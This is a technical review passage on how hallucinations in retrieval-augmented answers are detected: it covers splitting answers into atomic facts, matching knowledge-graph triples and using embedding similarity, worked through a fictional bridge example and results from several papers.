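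The worked examples in a prompt seemed to affect the splits more than the instruction did. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced similar splits, and the splits were identical for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Wanner and colleagues therefore rewrote the examples by hand, breaking each sentence down until each fact stated one property of a thing or one relation between two things. They based this on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, the theory that complex statements are built from such minimal facts.

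DecompScore, a measure for comparing splitters, is the average number of facts per text that the original sentences support. The splitting method introduced with it scored 42.3, against about 32 for the FActScore prompt. Splitting text more finely can raise the score, so the measure favours a method designed to do that.

Their most useful recommendation is to check every fact against the sentence it came from and discard those that the sentence does not support. With their own splitter, this removed 1.2 of 43.5 facts per biography. This check keeps facts the splitter wrongly added from counting against the answer. It cannot recover anything the splitter left out, and it would not flag "The Kestrel Bridge was closed in 2016", because that follows from the answer.

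### Facts that make sense on their own

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a step called decontextualisation after the split. A language model rewrites each fact so that it can stand alone, mainly by replacing pronouns and phrases such as "the bridge" with names. In "It was built by Reyes Ferries", for example, the model would replace "It" with a name so that a program can check the claim.

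VeriScore, by Song and colleagues (2024), splits and rewrites in one step. It moves a window along the text, so the model can read neighbouring sentences, and extracts only claims that evidence could verify. It keeps details of time and place inside the claim, so it should return the bridge's closure and its year as one claim. It produces fewer and longer claims than FActScore. In tests by Hu, Long and Wang, it extracted an average of 5.1 claims per ChatGPT answer, compared with 8.7 for FActScore.

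In *Molecular Facts* (2024), Gunjal and Durrett propose that each fact should have enough context to identify the entities in it, and no more. If there were two engineers called Ines Okafor, a fact about one of them would need a detail to tell them apart. But if the splitter writes "Ines Okafor designed the Kestrel Bridge, which Reyes Ferries built", it attaches a false claim about the builder to a true one about the designer, and a strict checker will reject both. DnDScore (2025) follows the same two principles.

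Some sentences are ambiguous even in context. For example, "The bridge replaced the ferry after it failed an inspection" could mean that either the bridge or the ferry failed. A splitter that has to return a fact will pick one reading, and the checker will then assess a claim that the answer may not have made. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, which first selects the sentences worth checking and can then label a sentence "Cannot be disambiguated". A developer can set sentences with this label aside or show them to a person.

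Later work supports a separate rewriting step. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared several procedures on 635 sentences that people had split by hand. The best one, in which Gemini 3 Pro rewrote each sentence before splitting it, reached an $F_1$ of 81.8%. Results were worse when the model skipped the rewriting, did it implicitly, or processed a whole answer at once. The test measured word overlap with the human versions, so good facts worded differently scored lower.

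### Splitters of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems combine these ideas. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses GPT-5.1 to split sentences and rewrite the facts. A smaller model then looks for facts that still depend on context, and further steps remove irrelevant and redundant ones. Each added step guards against a known fault but requires another call to a language model.

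TriQua, the system by Liu and colleagues, aims to keep facts short without losing their context. It writes simple facts as ordinary triples and attaches qualifiers to complex ones. For the French population, the triple is (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker marks which part is wrong, and the triple and each qualifier are scored separately, so a wrong year lowers the score by one unit out of three. In the bridge answer, the checker could reject "all traffic" and still accept the year 2016.

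Liu and colleagues compared three ways of splitting answers into atomic facts, testing them on 200 long answers by GPT-4. The language model Qwen3.5 did the splitting for all three and also judged the results.

| Splitter | Facts extracted | Follow from the answer | Make sense alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 5,198 | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore | 10,686 | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | 10,032 | 98.5% | 95.4% |

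A second judge, GLM-5, ranked the splitters in the same order. RefChecker extracted only about half as many facts as the others, which suggests that it missed some, but the test did not measure coverage. On biographies written by ChatGPT, which are simpler texts, at least 99% of each splitter's facts followed from the source. The problems with plain triples arose mainly with abstract or complicated statements.

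A prompt can also tell the splitter to keep details. In an experiment in *The Warrant Gap* (2026), the prompt requires every name, number, date, place and qualifier in a claim to appear in at least one fact. Dropping "to all traffic" would break this rule. One version of the experiment also checks each fact a second time with the full claim as context, which can reveal details lost in the split.

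Other researchers use training to improve the splitting. According to *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), Huang developed a set of quality scores called DecMetrics in 2025 because splits by language models seemed unstable, then used the scores to train a specialised splitter. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adapts the size of the facts to the checker. One of its checkers, a small Llama model, did not perform best on facts of the size that FActScore's prompt produces. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a small network of 4.73 million parameters to decide how far to split, and leaves the splitting and checking models unchanged.

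The remaining errors may be fairly harmless. *VetScore* (2026), on answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 splits. Eleven (9%) had a fault: five slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two contained an unresolved reference and one included an uninformative claim. When the researchers corrected these splits and ran the check again, the scores for those 11 texts changed by an average of 0.07, which is 0.006 when spread over all 120. An average can hide a serious error, though, and a split that lost "to all traffic" could be classed as having only "slightly changed the meaning".

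### Tests with and without splitting

The alternative is to give the checker whole sentences. Tang, Laban and Durrett tested this in *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small trained checkers. Their test set combined about 13,000 statements and their source documents from ten collections. They also split the statements into facts, typically two to four each, and accepted a statement only if the document supported every fact.

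Splitting made little difference to accuracy. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while its cost doubled from $107 to $212. The best MiniCheck model fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Two of the older checkers gained about a point, and two lost two or three points. Tang and colleagues concluded that developers should not split statements for checking until doing so clearly improves accuracy, but that splitting may still help a search for evidence.

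Rewriting statements to stand alone did not help either, although it changed 11% to 57% of them, depending on the collection. Each statement came with a document on the same subject, so a checker could often guess what a pronoun meant. The researchers still expect rewriting to matter in retrieval-augmented generation, where a vague statement can lead the search to the wrong documents.

Hu, Long and Wang varied the splitter, the checker and the length of the text. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of their combinations. WiCE is a collection of Wikipedia claims with its own splitting prompt, FELM contains longer answers by ChatGPT, and AlignScore is an older trained checker.

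| Texts | Checker | No split | VeriScore | WiCE prompt | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims (WiCE) | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Single claims (WiCE) | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| Answers (FELM) | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Answers (FELM) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting single claims improved the weak checker's score slightly but lowered the strong checker's score a lot. On the longer answers, MiniCheck gained about two points with two of the splitters. Most of the loss came from FActScore's very small facts, which lowered MiniCheck's score by nine points on single claims and GPT-4o-mini's by seven on the longer answers.

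Hu, Long and Wang then examined cases in which the check was right without splitting but wrong with it. They found four kinds of error: missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changed meaning. FActScore tended to split too much, and VeriScore tended to leave things out.

They also had a language model list the errors in each split and then write a better one. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this raised FActScore's result on the FELM answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting, so bad splits had caused much of the loss. Self-correction helped on average in their tests, but *CREDENCE* shows that it can make individual cases worse.

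Splitting short claims still does not improve checking with stronger models. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests, Qwen3.5 checked claims against supplied evidence. Its $F_1$ was 86.2% without splitting, compared with 85.9% using TriQua, 83.6% using VeriScore and 81.1% using RefChecker. With a smaller version of the model, the unsplit check led TriQua by four points. Splitting mostly made the checker reject more supported claims, because a claim failed if any one of its facts was rejected. When Liu and colleagues reviewed 50 of TriQua's errors with the smaller model, they traced many to wrong or ambiguous labels in the test data, so the real gap may be narrower.

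RefChecker, by contrast, found that checking triples worked better than checking sentences or whole answers. The Llama 2 answers it checked averaged about 150 tokens, far longer than the roughly 34-token claims in WiCE.

### When simpler facts outweigh the added errors

Hu, Long and Wang express the trade-off as a formula. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$. The original text has complexity $k_o$, and its facts have a lower average complexity $k_d$. If $e_r$ is the error from one search for evidence, and $E$ is the combined error from splitting and from searching separately for every fact, the gain from splitting is:

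$$\Delta A = A(k_d)(1 - E) - A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$

When the passages are already available, the search error $e_r$ is zero. Suppose a weak checker judges 60% of whole sentences and 75% of simple facts correctly, and splitting introduces an error of 10%. Splitting then raises its accuracy from 60% to 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%. A strong checker might judge 90% of sentences and 94% of facts correctly, and the same splitting error would lower its accuracy from 90% to 84.6%. Splitting helps the weak checker as long as the splitting error is below 20%, but it helps the strong one only if the error is below about 4%.

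These numbers are invented, and Hu, Long and Wang did not measure $E$. The formula also treats all errors alike, although an omission can hide a false claim, while an ambiguous fact is more likely to cause a false alarm. It still explains why splitting an answer helps a better checker less.

Splitting helps more with longer texts, because they leave more room for simplification. Hu, Long and Wang tested this by joining statements from Bing Chat answers into texts of one to nine sentences and having GPT-4o split each text into a set number of facts. For a single sentence, $F_1$ fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine facts. For nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six facts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of facts was generally no higher than the number of sentences. FActScore split text much more finely, into over four facts per ChatGPT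 sentence.

The benefit of splitting also depends on the evidence supplied with each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, collected 399 complex rumours from Twitter and had people mark the relevant evidence for each part. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the rumours true or false. Its $F_1$ was 56.4% without splitting and 62.7% when it was given the parts, a correct verdict on each and the matching evidence. When the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after every part, its $F_1$ was 58.7%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

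This improvement depended on the correct verdicts. Without them, the model scored 54.9% even with matching evidence, which is worse than with no splitting. A real checker has to produce those verdicts itself. On a larger collection, MMM-Fact, Akhter and colleagues supplied the parts without verdicts and repeated the same evidence for each part, and $F_1$ fell from 75.5% to 68.8%. Many checks of retrieved text also compare every fact with the same set of passages, so finding the relevant sentences for each fact first may be as important as the split.

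Splitting also removes the connections between facts. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that a set of statements can be impossible even when each one looks plausible and every pair is compatible. For example, an answer could place the bridge's opening before the ferry's last trip, that trip before an election, and the election before the bridge's opening. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. If the retrieved passages disagree about the order of events, each claim might have support in at least one of them.

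Even where splitting does not improve accuracy, it shows which part of an answer failed. Tang and colleagues recommend it for this purpose but advise against using it to gain accuracy. A developer could avoid most of the extra work by checking whole sentences first and splitting only those that fail, but any error the first check missed would go unnoticed. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports a recurring mistake of this kind, in which the checker accepted an unsplit statement with several parts because the evidence supported only some of them.

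## Comparing the answer's graph with the passages' graph

After turning the answer and the passages into graphs, a program can look up each of the answer's triples in the passages' graph, but it needs a rule for when two triples match. A strict rule rejects correct facts worded differently in the answer, while a loose one accepts false facts that resemble something in the passages.

The table shows this for two triples about the fictional Kestrel Bridge. The context graph records Ines Okafor as the designer. It links the bridge to Reyes Ferries only through the ferry that the company ran and the bridge replaced.

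| Matching rule | (Kestrel Bridge, architect, Ines Okafor), true | (Kestrel Bridge, built by, Reyes Ferries), false |
|---|---|---|
| Identical triple | Rejects | Rejects |
| Same entities, compatible relation | Accepts | Rejects |
| Similar embeddings | Accepts | May accept |
| Any path between the entities | Accepts | Accepts |

Methods that compare whole graphs give the answer a single score, so they don't accept or reject individual triples.

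### Identical triples

*SMATCH++* (2023), a framework for comparing graphs of sentence meaning, writes the strictest rule for matching triples as $\mathbb{1}[t = t']$, which is 1 if two triples are the same and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a triple with "designed by" scores 0 against one with "architect", just as it does against one with "demolished by".

The matching rule also has to cover word order. *Knowledge Graph Generation From Text* (2022) scores graphs with scripts from the WebNLG 2020 contest, in which a "strict" match requires the same words in the same roles, while a "partial" match ignores roles and accepts incomplete overlap. Roles matter in fact checking because (Tenant, pays, Landlord) and (Landlord, pays, Tenant) contain the same words but make different claims.

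A checker should measure how much of the answer graph the context graph contains. Measures that compare complete graphs also penalize an answer for what it leaves out. *PiVe* (2023), which describes a way to improve graphs written by language models, counts how many of these graphs are identical to a reference graph. It also reports edit distance, the number of node and edge additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one graph into the other. Both measures suit extraction, where the graph should contain everything in the reference, but an answer only has to contain what the user asked for. If the user asks who designed the Kestrel Bridge, an answer that names only the designer is correct. Its graph would still score badly on both measures because it lacks the ferry, the dates and everything else in the passage.

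### The same entities with a compatible relation

HalluGraph, which Noël and colleagues built for legal documents, compares the two graphs using two scores. An entity in the answer matches one in the source if both have the same type and the same text after normalisation. A relation matches if it connects matching entities and has a compatible label, though Noël and colleagues do not specify how close two labels must be.

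Entity grounding (EG) is the share of the answer's entities that have a match, and relation preservation (RP) is the share of its relations that do. A weighted average combines them into the composite fidelity index (CFI):

$$EG = \frac{|\{v \in V_a : v \text{ has a match in } V_c \cup V_q\}|}{|V_a|}$$

$$RP = \frac{|\{e \in E_a : e \text{ has a match in } E_c \cup E_q\}|}{|E_a|}$$

$$CFI = \alpha \cdot EG + (1-\alpha) \cdot RP$$

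$V$ stands for entities and $E$ for relations. The subscripts $a$, $c$ and $q$ refer to the graphs of the answer, the context and the user's question. Noël and colleagues tune the weight $\alpha$ by cross-validation and typically get about 0.7, because entities separated good answers from bad ones better than relations did.

Suppose the extractor turns the bridge answer into these five triples:

| Triple from the answer | Match in the context graph | Supported by the passage |
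|---|---|---|
| (Kestrel Bridge, designed by, Ines Okafor) | Yes | Yes |
| (Kestrel Bridge, built by, Reyes Ferries) | No | No |
| (Kestrel Bridge, opened in, 1932) | Yes | Yes |
| (Kestrel Bridge, has length, 240 metres) | No | No |
| (Kestrel Bridge, closed in, 2016) | Yes | No, because the answer said "to all traffic" |

The answer graph has six entities: the bridge, Okafor, Reyes Ferries, 1932, 2016 and 240 metres. All but the length are in the context graph, so entity grounding is 5/6. Three of the five relations match, so relation preservation is 3/5. With a weight of 0.7 on entity grounding, the score is 0.7 × 5/6 + 0.3 × 3/5, or 0.76.

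That score is generous for an answer with only two supported facts out of five. The false claim about the closure passes because the extractor dropped the closure's scope from both texts, leaving identical triples. If the extractor had written (Kestrel Bridge, closed to, all traffic) for the answer, "all traffic" would have replaced 2016 as the sixth entity and had no match. Entity grounding would then be 4/6, relation preservation 2/5 and the score 0.59.

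The high weight on entities also lets some false answers score better than partly correct ones. If the answer were only "Reyes Ferries built the Kestrel Bridge", both entities would match but the relation would not, and the answer would score 0.70. An answer that gave the correct designer and the invented length would score 0.62.

Including the question's graph helps when an answer repeats a name that only the user mentioned, but it has a risk too. If the user asks "When did Reyes Ferries build the Kestrel Bridge?", the question supplies the false triple about the builder. The bridge answer then has four matching relations and scores 0.82, although the passage doesn't support the claim.

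*Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) notes that two triples can connect the same entities with different relations and both be correct. For example, Okafor could have designed the bridge and later inspected it. The paper's method therefore treats a mismatch between relations as a warning rather than proof of an error. Such cases made up only 1.9% of the paper's data, but the method compared repeated answers to the same question, which tend to contain similar facts. A retrieved passage and an answer may differ more.

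### HalluGraph's tests

Noël and colleagues tested HalluGraph on about 1,100 question-answer pairs. Half came from 25 commercial leases and half from 25 appeal court opinions, and the documents averaged 450 words. They made a false version of each correct answer by replacing names or inserting contradictions such as inconsistent calculations. They compared HalluGraph with an older entailment model and with BERTScore, which uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to measure how similar two texts are. The table gives each method's AUC.

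| Documents | HalluGraph | Entailment model | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Court cases | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

HalluGraph's advantage over an entailment model that reads the text is large for court cases but only 0.02 for contracts. On a subset of contracts with convoluted clauses, its AUC fell to 0.85, mainly because the extractor missed entities.

Most of HalluGraph's accuracy came from matching entities. Entity grounding alone had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for relation preservation alone and 0.89 for the two combined. This fits the errors in the test. In one example, Noël and colleagues replaced "Westfield Properties LLC" with "Parkview Realty Inc." If the new name appears nowhere in the lease, a program can find the error by checking names alone.

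Errors that models make on their own can be harder to detect. Noël and colleagues warn that an answer might swap Tenant and Landlord in a payment obligation. Both parties are in the contract, so entity grounding would be perfect, and only the much weaker relation score could reveal the swap. The AUC of 0.94 therefore probably overstates how well the method detects errors that rearrange names from the source.

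HalluGraph also needs enough text to build a graph. On TruthfulQA, where texts average 85 words and about six entities, its AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. More than 70% of the cases had empty or nearly empty graphs. HalluGraph leaves relation preservation out of the score when the answer has no relations, but the score then depends on a few names.

TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, apply a similar rule to a set of measures for graph-based search. When a share's denominator is zero, they report "N/A" and count how often this happens. This is safer than assigning a number, because 0 would look like a failed check and 1 like a passed one. A developer could also send such answers to a checker that reads the text.

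### What "provably grounded" means

HalluGraph formally guarantees that entity grounding and relation preservation both equal 1 if the answer graph fits inside the combined graph of the context and question with its labels unchanged. Noël and colleagues conclude that such an answer is "provably grounded".

The first statement follows almost directly from the definitions, because every entity and relation in the answer then has a match. But it is about the extracted graphs, so it doesn't establish the conclusion, which is about the texts. The false closure is a counterexample. Its bare triple is in the context graph, so an answer that stated only that triple would score 1 on both measures, although the passage mentions only lorries.

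To prove anything about the texts, Noël and colleagues would also have to assume that the extractor keeps every detail that affects whether the answer is supported, and that it adds nothing to the context graph that the passages don't state. Extractors regularly fail at both. The question's graph is another problem, because a false assumption in the user's question can complete the match.

The guarantee also holds only if the labels on nodes include the entities' names. Noël and colleagues define these labels as entity types, such as "organisation". Taken literally, that means a graph about Parkview Realty could fit inside a graph about Westfield Properties, because both are organisations.

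A supported answer can also fail to match the context graph. For example, the passage entails "The Kestrel Bridge opened before 1940", but the graph has no node for 1940.

### Similar embeddings

A program can also compare triples or names by their embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

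The program accepts a match if the similarity exceeds a set threshold. This handles paraphrases such as "architect" and "designed by", but a wrong date or a reversed relation may change the embedding very little.

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to filter out such accidental matches. The method compares each name, number or noun phrase in an answer with the most relevant stretch of the retrieved text. It combines scores for shared words, similar embeddings and matching numbers, and subtracts a penalty if simple patterns reveal a contradiction. It then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing punctuation or leaving out the strongest piece of evidence, and treats a match as suspect if it disappears.

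Most of these changes would not expose the false builder in the bridge answer, because "Reyes Ferries" stays in the passage no matter how a program formats it. Leaving out the strongest evidence would remove the name, but also the opening year, which is correct and appears only once.

Jia and colleagues use these scores to produce training data in which tags mark unsupported entities, then train a language model on it. With Llama 2 13B, the trained detector reached an AUC of 0.879 on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, compared with 0.846 for the best rival method. That result is for a trained language model reading text, so it doesn't show how well the matching scores work alone.

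### Paths through several edges

Some facts can only be checked by combining several triples. *FactKG* (2023), a collection of claims for testing fact-checkers, includes the claim that a company in Papenburg built the ship AIDAstella. The graph supports this claim if it contains (AIDAstella, ShipBuilder, x) and (x, location, Papenburg) for the same company x, so the program has to find a path of two edges with the right relations.

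An older approach gives a claim more support the closer its two entities are in the graph. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues did this in *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks* (2015), using a graph extracted from Wikipedia. They tested tens of thousands of claims about history, geography, entertainment and biography, and true claims consistently received more support than false ones.

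But a path only shows that two entities are connected in some way. In the context graph for the bridge passage, a path leads from the Kestrel Bridge to the ferry and on to Reyes Ferries. A program that accepts any path would therefore accept a claim that Reyes Ferries built, owns or designed the bridge.

*Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (2017) describes two refinements. The first favours paths through entities with few connections. A path through "1932", for example, could link the bridge to everything else in a large graph that happened that year, so it should count for little. The second favours paths whose relations are similar to the one in the claim. "Ran" and "replaced" have little to do with building, so the claim about Reyes Ferries would get less support.

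TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues' Reasoning Readiness Score is the share of entity pairs in a question that are connected by a path in the retrieved part of the graph. A low score can indicate, before the model writes its answer, that the search missed a link, but a high score does not show that the answer is right.

### Looking up neighbouring triples with DARE

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, combined path search with a language model that judges what the search finds. They check claims against DBpedia, an outside graph built from Wikipedia, but the procedure could also run on a context graph:

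1. **Look up neighbours.** A program collects every triple that contains an entity from the claim. The language model keeps the most relevant ones.
2. **Argue both sides.** One prompt tells the model to argue that the triples support the claim and another tells it to argue that they refute it. Each argument gets a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. **Decide or continue.** If the two scores differ by at least 0.5, the model compares the arguments and gives a verdict. Otherwise the program adds the entities it has just found and repeats the search, up to five times in total.

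One test claim is that Aaron Boogaard came from Canada, where one of the languages is French. The first search finds his birthplace but nothing about languages, and the scores are 0.55 for and 0.45 against. The program then looks up Canada's neighbours in the graph and finds the triple for French. The scores become 0.95 and 0.10, and the model accepts the claim.

In the formula that Li and colleagues give, each side keeps its highest score from any round, so the score against the claim in the example should stay at 0.45. The difference would then be 0.50, just enough to end the search. The paper instead gives a difference of 0.85, which uses only the second round's scores. Keeping the highest scores means that one argument scored too high in an early round can affect all later rounds.

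Using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, DARE correctly judged 88.12% of FactKG's 9,041 test claims. The best earlier method in the comparison, which had GPT-4o write small search programs, scored 86.82%. DARE was more accurate on claims that need only one triple (94.44%) than on those that need a path (77.28%).

Part of that accuracy may come from the wording of the claims. BERT, an older language model trained on FactKG's claims, scored 70.06% on the path claims without access to the graph, only seven points below DARE. FactKG's false path claims also come from replacing an entity in a true claim, so they reveal little about errors where the entities are right but the relation is wrong.

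Accuracy depended heavily on the language model, which had to judge the triples well even when the search found the right ones. When Li and colleagues replaced the two-sided argument with a single assessment, the model accepted too many claims and accuracy fell to 63.20%, below the 65.20% that BERT achieved overall without evidence. Accuracy was 70.11% with only one round of search, and 72.21% when the model received every neighbouring triple instead of a selection.

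FactKG labels every claim as supported or refuted. A context graph covers far less than DBpedia, so a checker for retrieved passages would also need a way to handle claims that the graph doesn't mention.

In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) train a small neural network to judge answers that a language model has picked from an existing graph. The network uses information about each answer, its neighbours and the question. Telling the language model which answers the network had flagged raised the $F_1$ of the answers by 13.0 to 14.5 points. But Sawczyn and colleagues train a separate network for each question-answering set-up. They also count any answer outside the reference list as a hallucination, so the network learns to predict whether an answer is correct rather than whether the passages support it.

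### Comparing whole graphs with KEA Explain

KEA Explain, by Haskins and Adams, compares the shape of the two graphs as well as their contents. For each triple in the answer, it selects the source triple with the most similar embedding. It then groups entities and relations with similar meanings under one label, so that "Paris" and "capital of France" count as the same. Finally, it uses a graph kernel to score how similar the two graphs are, from 0 to 1, and marks the text as a hallucination if the score is below a set threshold.

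The kernel is called Weisfeiler-Lehman. It starts by counting the labels that the two graphs share. Then it gives every node a new label made from its old label and those of its neighbours, and counts again. After several rounds, a node's label reflects a large part of the graph around it. If $\phi(G)$ is the list of all label counts for a graph $G$, the kernel and its usual normalised form are:

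$$k(G,G') = \langle \phi(G), \phi(G') \rangle \qquad \hat{k}(G,G') = \frac{k(G,G')}{\sqrt{k(G,G)\,k(G',G')}}$$

For the bridge answer, suppose the program selects the source triples for the designer, the opening year and the closure, plus the two about the ferry, and merges no labels. Each graph then has six nodes, five of which appear in both. After one round of relabelling, only Okafor, 1932 and 2016 still match, because their one neighbour is the bridge in both graphs. The bridge now has a different label in each graph because its neighbours differ. After the second round nothing matches, because that difference has spread to the bridge's neighbours. Haskins and Adams use five rounds, so the normalised score is (5 + 3) / 36, or 0.22.

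This spreading lets the kernel detect that Reyes Ferries is in the wrong place, even though the name is in both graphs. But the errors also lower the score of the correct facts around them, and the false closure still doesn't lower the score because its triple is the same in both graphs. The kernel, as Haskins and Adams define it, also counts only node labels, so "designed by" and "demolished by" would give the same score unless their program stores relations as nodes.

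Whether 0.22 counts as a hallucination depends on the threshold. Haskins and Adams chose the threshold that gave the best result on each test. They used 0.15 for SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and 0.5 for QAGS-C, a smaller one. The bridge answer would pass at 0.15 but fail at 0.5.

Even with these tuned thresholds, KEA Explain's balanced accuracy was a modest 76.1% on SummEval and 71.1% on QAGS-C. GraphEval, which compares triples from the summary directly with the article's text, reached 79.2% and 78.1% with its best checker. On SummEval, only 27.6% of the summaries that KEA Explain flagged contained real errors, which means about 2.6 false alarms for every correct warning.

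A third test used biographies written by GPT-3 and facts from Wikidata. KEA Explain's balanced accuracy was 52.3%, hardly better than guessing. Its $F_1$ was 84.1%, but a program that flagged every sentence would also have an $F_1$ of about 84%, because about 73% of the sentences were false.

For the two summary tests, the language model receives both texts in a single prompt and produces both graphs, with instructions to use the same names in each and to express similar triples in the same way. This prevents many false mismatches, but the model could also remove a real difference, for example by writing "closed" for both "closed to lorries" and "closed to all traffic".

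KEA Explain also explains its verdicts. It looks for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third, such as (France, capital city, Paris) and (France, capital, Rome), and a language model describes the conflict. One explanation noted that the cricketer Ben Stokes had broken his wrist, not his neck. The rule can find a false conflict when a relation has several correct values, as with the languages of Canada. Haskins and Adams rated 20 explanations on a five-point scale, and the average rating fell from 4.85 for the worst summaries to 3.15 for those with subtler errors.

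### Linking sentences by similarity

Building a graph from sentences takes less computation than extracting triples, which is slow and loses detail. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, makes a node for the question, each retrieved passage and each answer sentence of more than ten tokens. A program links a passage to an answer sentence if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.4, and links passages to the question and to each other in the same way. It then calculates five measures, including the share of answer sentences linked to at least one passage and the share that have a path to the question.

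Shen applied this to 5,767 answers from RAGTruth, written by six language models from 2023. Shen trained a simple classifier on 4,892 of them, using all five measures, and it had an AUC of 0.556 on the other 875. The share of answer sentences with a link had a slightly higher AUC on its own, at 0.589. Both are close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, bad answers scored higher on average than good ones. The AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.244, meaning that a bad answer outscored a good one in about three of every four pairs. When Shen reversed the scores for these three models, the overall AUC rose to 0.669. But to do the same, a developer would have to know which model wrote each answer and whether to reverse that model's scores.

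Shen's explanation is that these models' false answers closely follow the wording of their sources. When asked how to clean under a laptop keyboard without removing the keys, GPT-4 gave an answer that included an unsupported step but stayed close to the passages' wording. It received the highest possible score, 1.00. By contrast, Llama 2 13B's answer to a question about a phone's operating system mentioned a SIM card, which was not in the passages. None of the answer's sentences had a link to a passage, so it got the lowest possible score.

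Echoing works because a sentence embedding mainly reflects topic and wording. "The bridge was closed to all traffic in 2016" has the same subject, event and year as the passage, and differs only in which vehicles the closure covered. The program averages this difference into a representation of the whole sentence, so it has little effect. A correct answer in the model's own words can be further from the passage than a false one that copies most of the passage's wording.

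Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, found the same weakness in other data. He set each detector to catch about 95% of the bad answers and measured how many good ones it flagged. When the bad answers were answers to other questions, his detector flagged no good answers. When ChatGPT wrote the bad answers, his detector flagged every good answer, and so did a detector that used a large OpenAI embedding model. Sinha examined 30 of the ChatGPT errors by hand and found that 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences from the source. Testing with swapped answers can therefore make a similarity check look far better than it is.

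The reversal that Shen found is less certain than the general weakness. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rarely gave bad answers, so the test set probably contains only about 6 from GPT-4 and 11 from GPT-3.5. The result also depends on the similarity threshold. This table shows how much higher good answers scored than bad ones, so a negative number means the signal was reversed:

| Model | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.6 |
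|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.016 | +0.037 |
| Llama 2 13B | +0.029 | +0.092 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.010 | +0.094 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.008 | +0.102 |
| GPT-4 | −0.038 | +0.019 |

At a threshold of 0.6, good answers scored higher for all six models. Shen regards 0.4 as the best setting because it separates the model families most clearly, but a threshold at which good answers score higher for every model would be more useful for detecting errors. Shen does not report AUCs at 0.6, so the signal there may still be weak.

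Similarity can still be used to find evidence if a different method judges whether the evidence supports the answer. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) describes GraphEval+, which extracts triples from both texts and uses embeddings to find the source triples closest to each answer triple. An entailment model then checks whether those source triples support the answer triple. Entailment models have difficulty with long texts, but here the input is a few short statements instead of a whole passage. The model could detect that a bridge that opened in 1932 did not open in 1952, even though the two triples are similar. But it would still accept the false claim about the closure, because the word "lorries" is in the passage and not in the triples.

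## Checking each fact against the text of the passages

A program can avoid the losses in a context graph by splitting only the answer into triples and comparing each triple with the text of the passages. Every word of the passages then remains available as evidence.

Suppose the extractor turns the last claim in the answer about the fictional Kestrel Bridge into (Kestrel Bridge, closed to, all traffic). The passage mentions only lorries, so a checker that reads the passage can reject the triple. The table compares this check with a check against a context graph that contains only (Kestrel Bridge, closed in, 2016).

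| Triple | Checked against the context graph | Checked against the passage |
|---|---|---|
| (Kestrel Bridge, closed to, all traffic) | Rejects | Rejects |
| (Kestrel Bridge, closed to, lorries) | Rejects, wrongly | Accepts |
| (Kestrel Bridge, closed in, 2016) | Accepts | Accepts |

The graph correctly rejects "all traffic", but only by luck, since it would also reject "lorries". Checking against the text of the passages avoids errors in extracting triples from them, but the check can still go wrong if the triple extracted from the answer omits "to all traffic", as the last row shows.

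This design also allows longer triples. A long relation label is hard to match to a label in another graph, but an entailment model can compare it with a sentence.

### GraphEval

GraphEval uses one call to a language model to turn the answer into triples, giving the model only the answer. In their 2024 prompt, Sansford and colleagues tell the model not to split related information across triples, because that could change the meaning, and to discard any triple that doesn't make sense when read as a sentence. In one worked example, Italy had 3.6 times more coronavirus cases than China, and the whole comparison becomes the relation between the two countries. An extractor that followed this pattern could write (Kestrel Bridge, closed in 2016 to, all traffic), which keeps the year and the scope in one triple.

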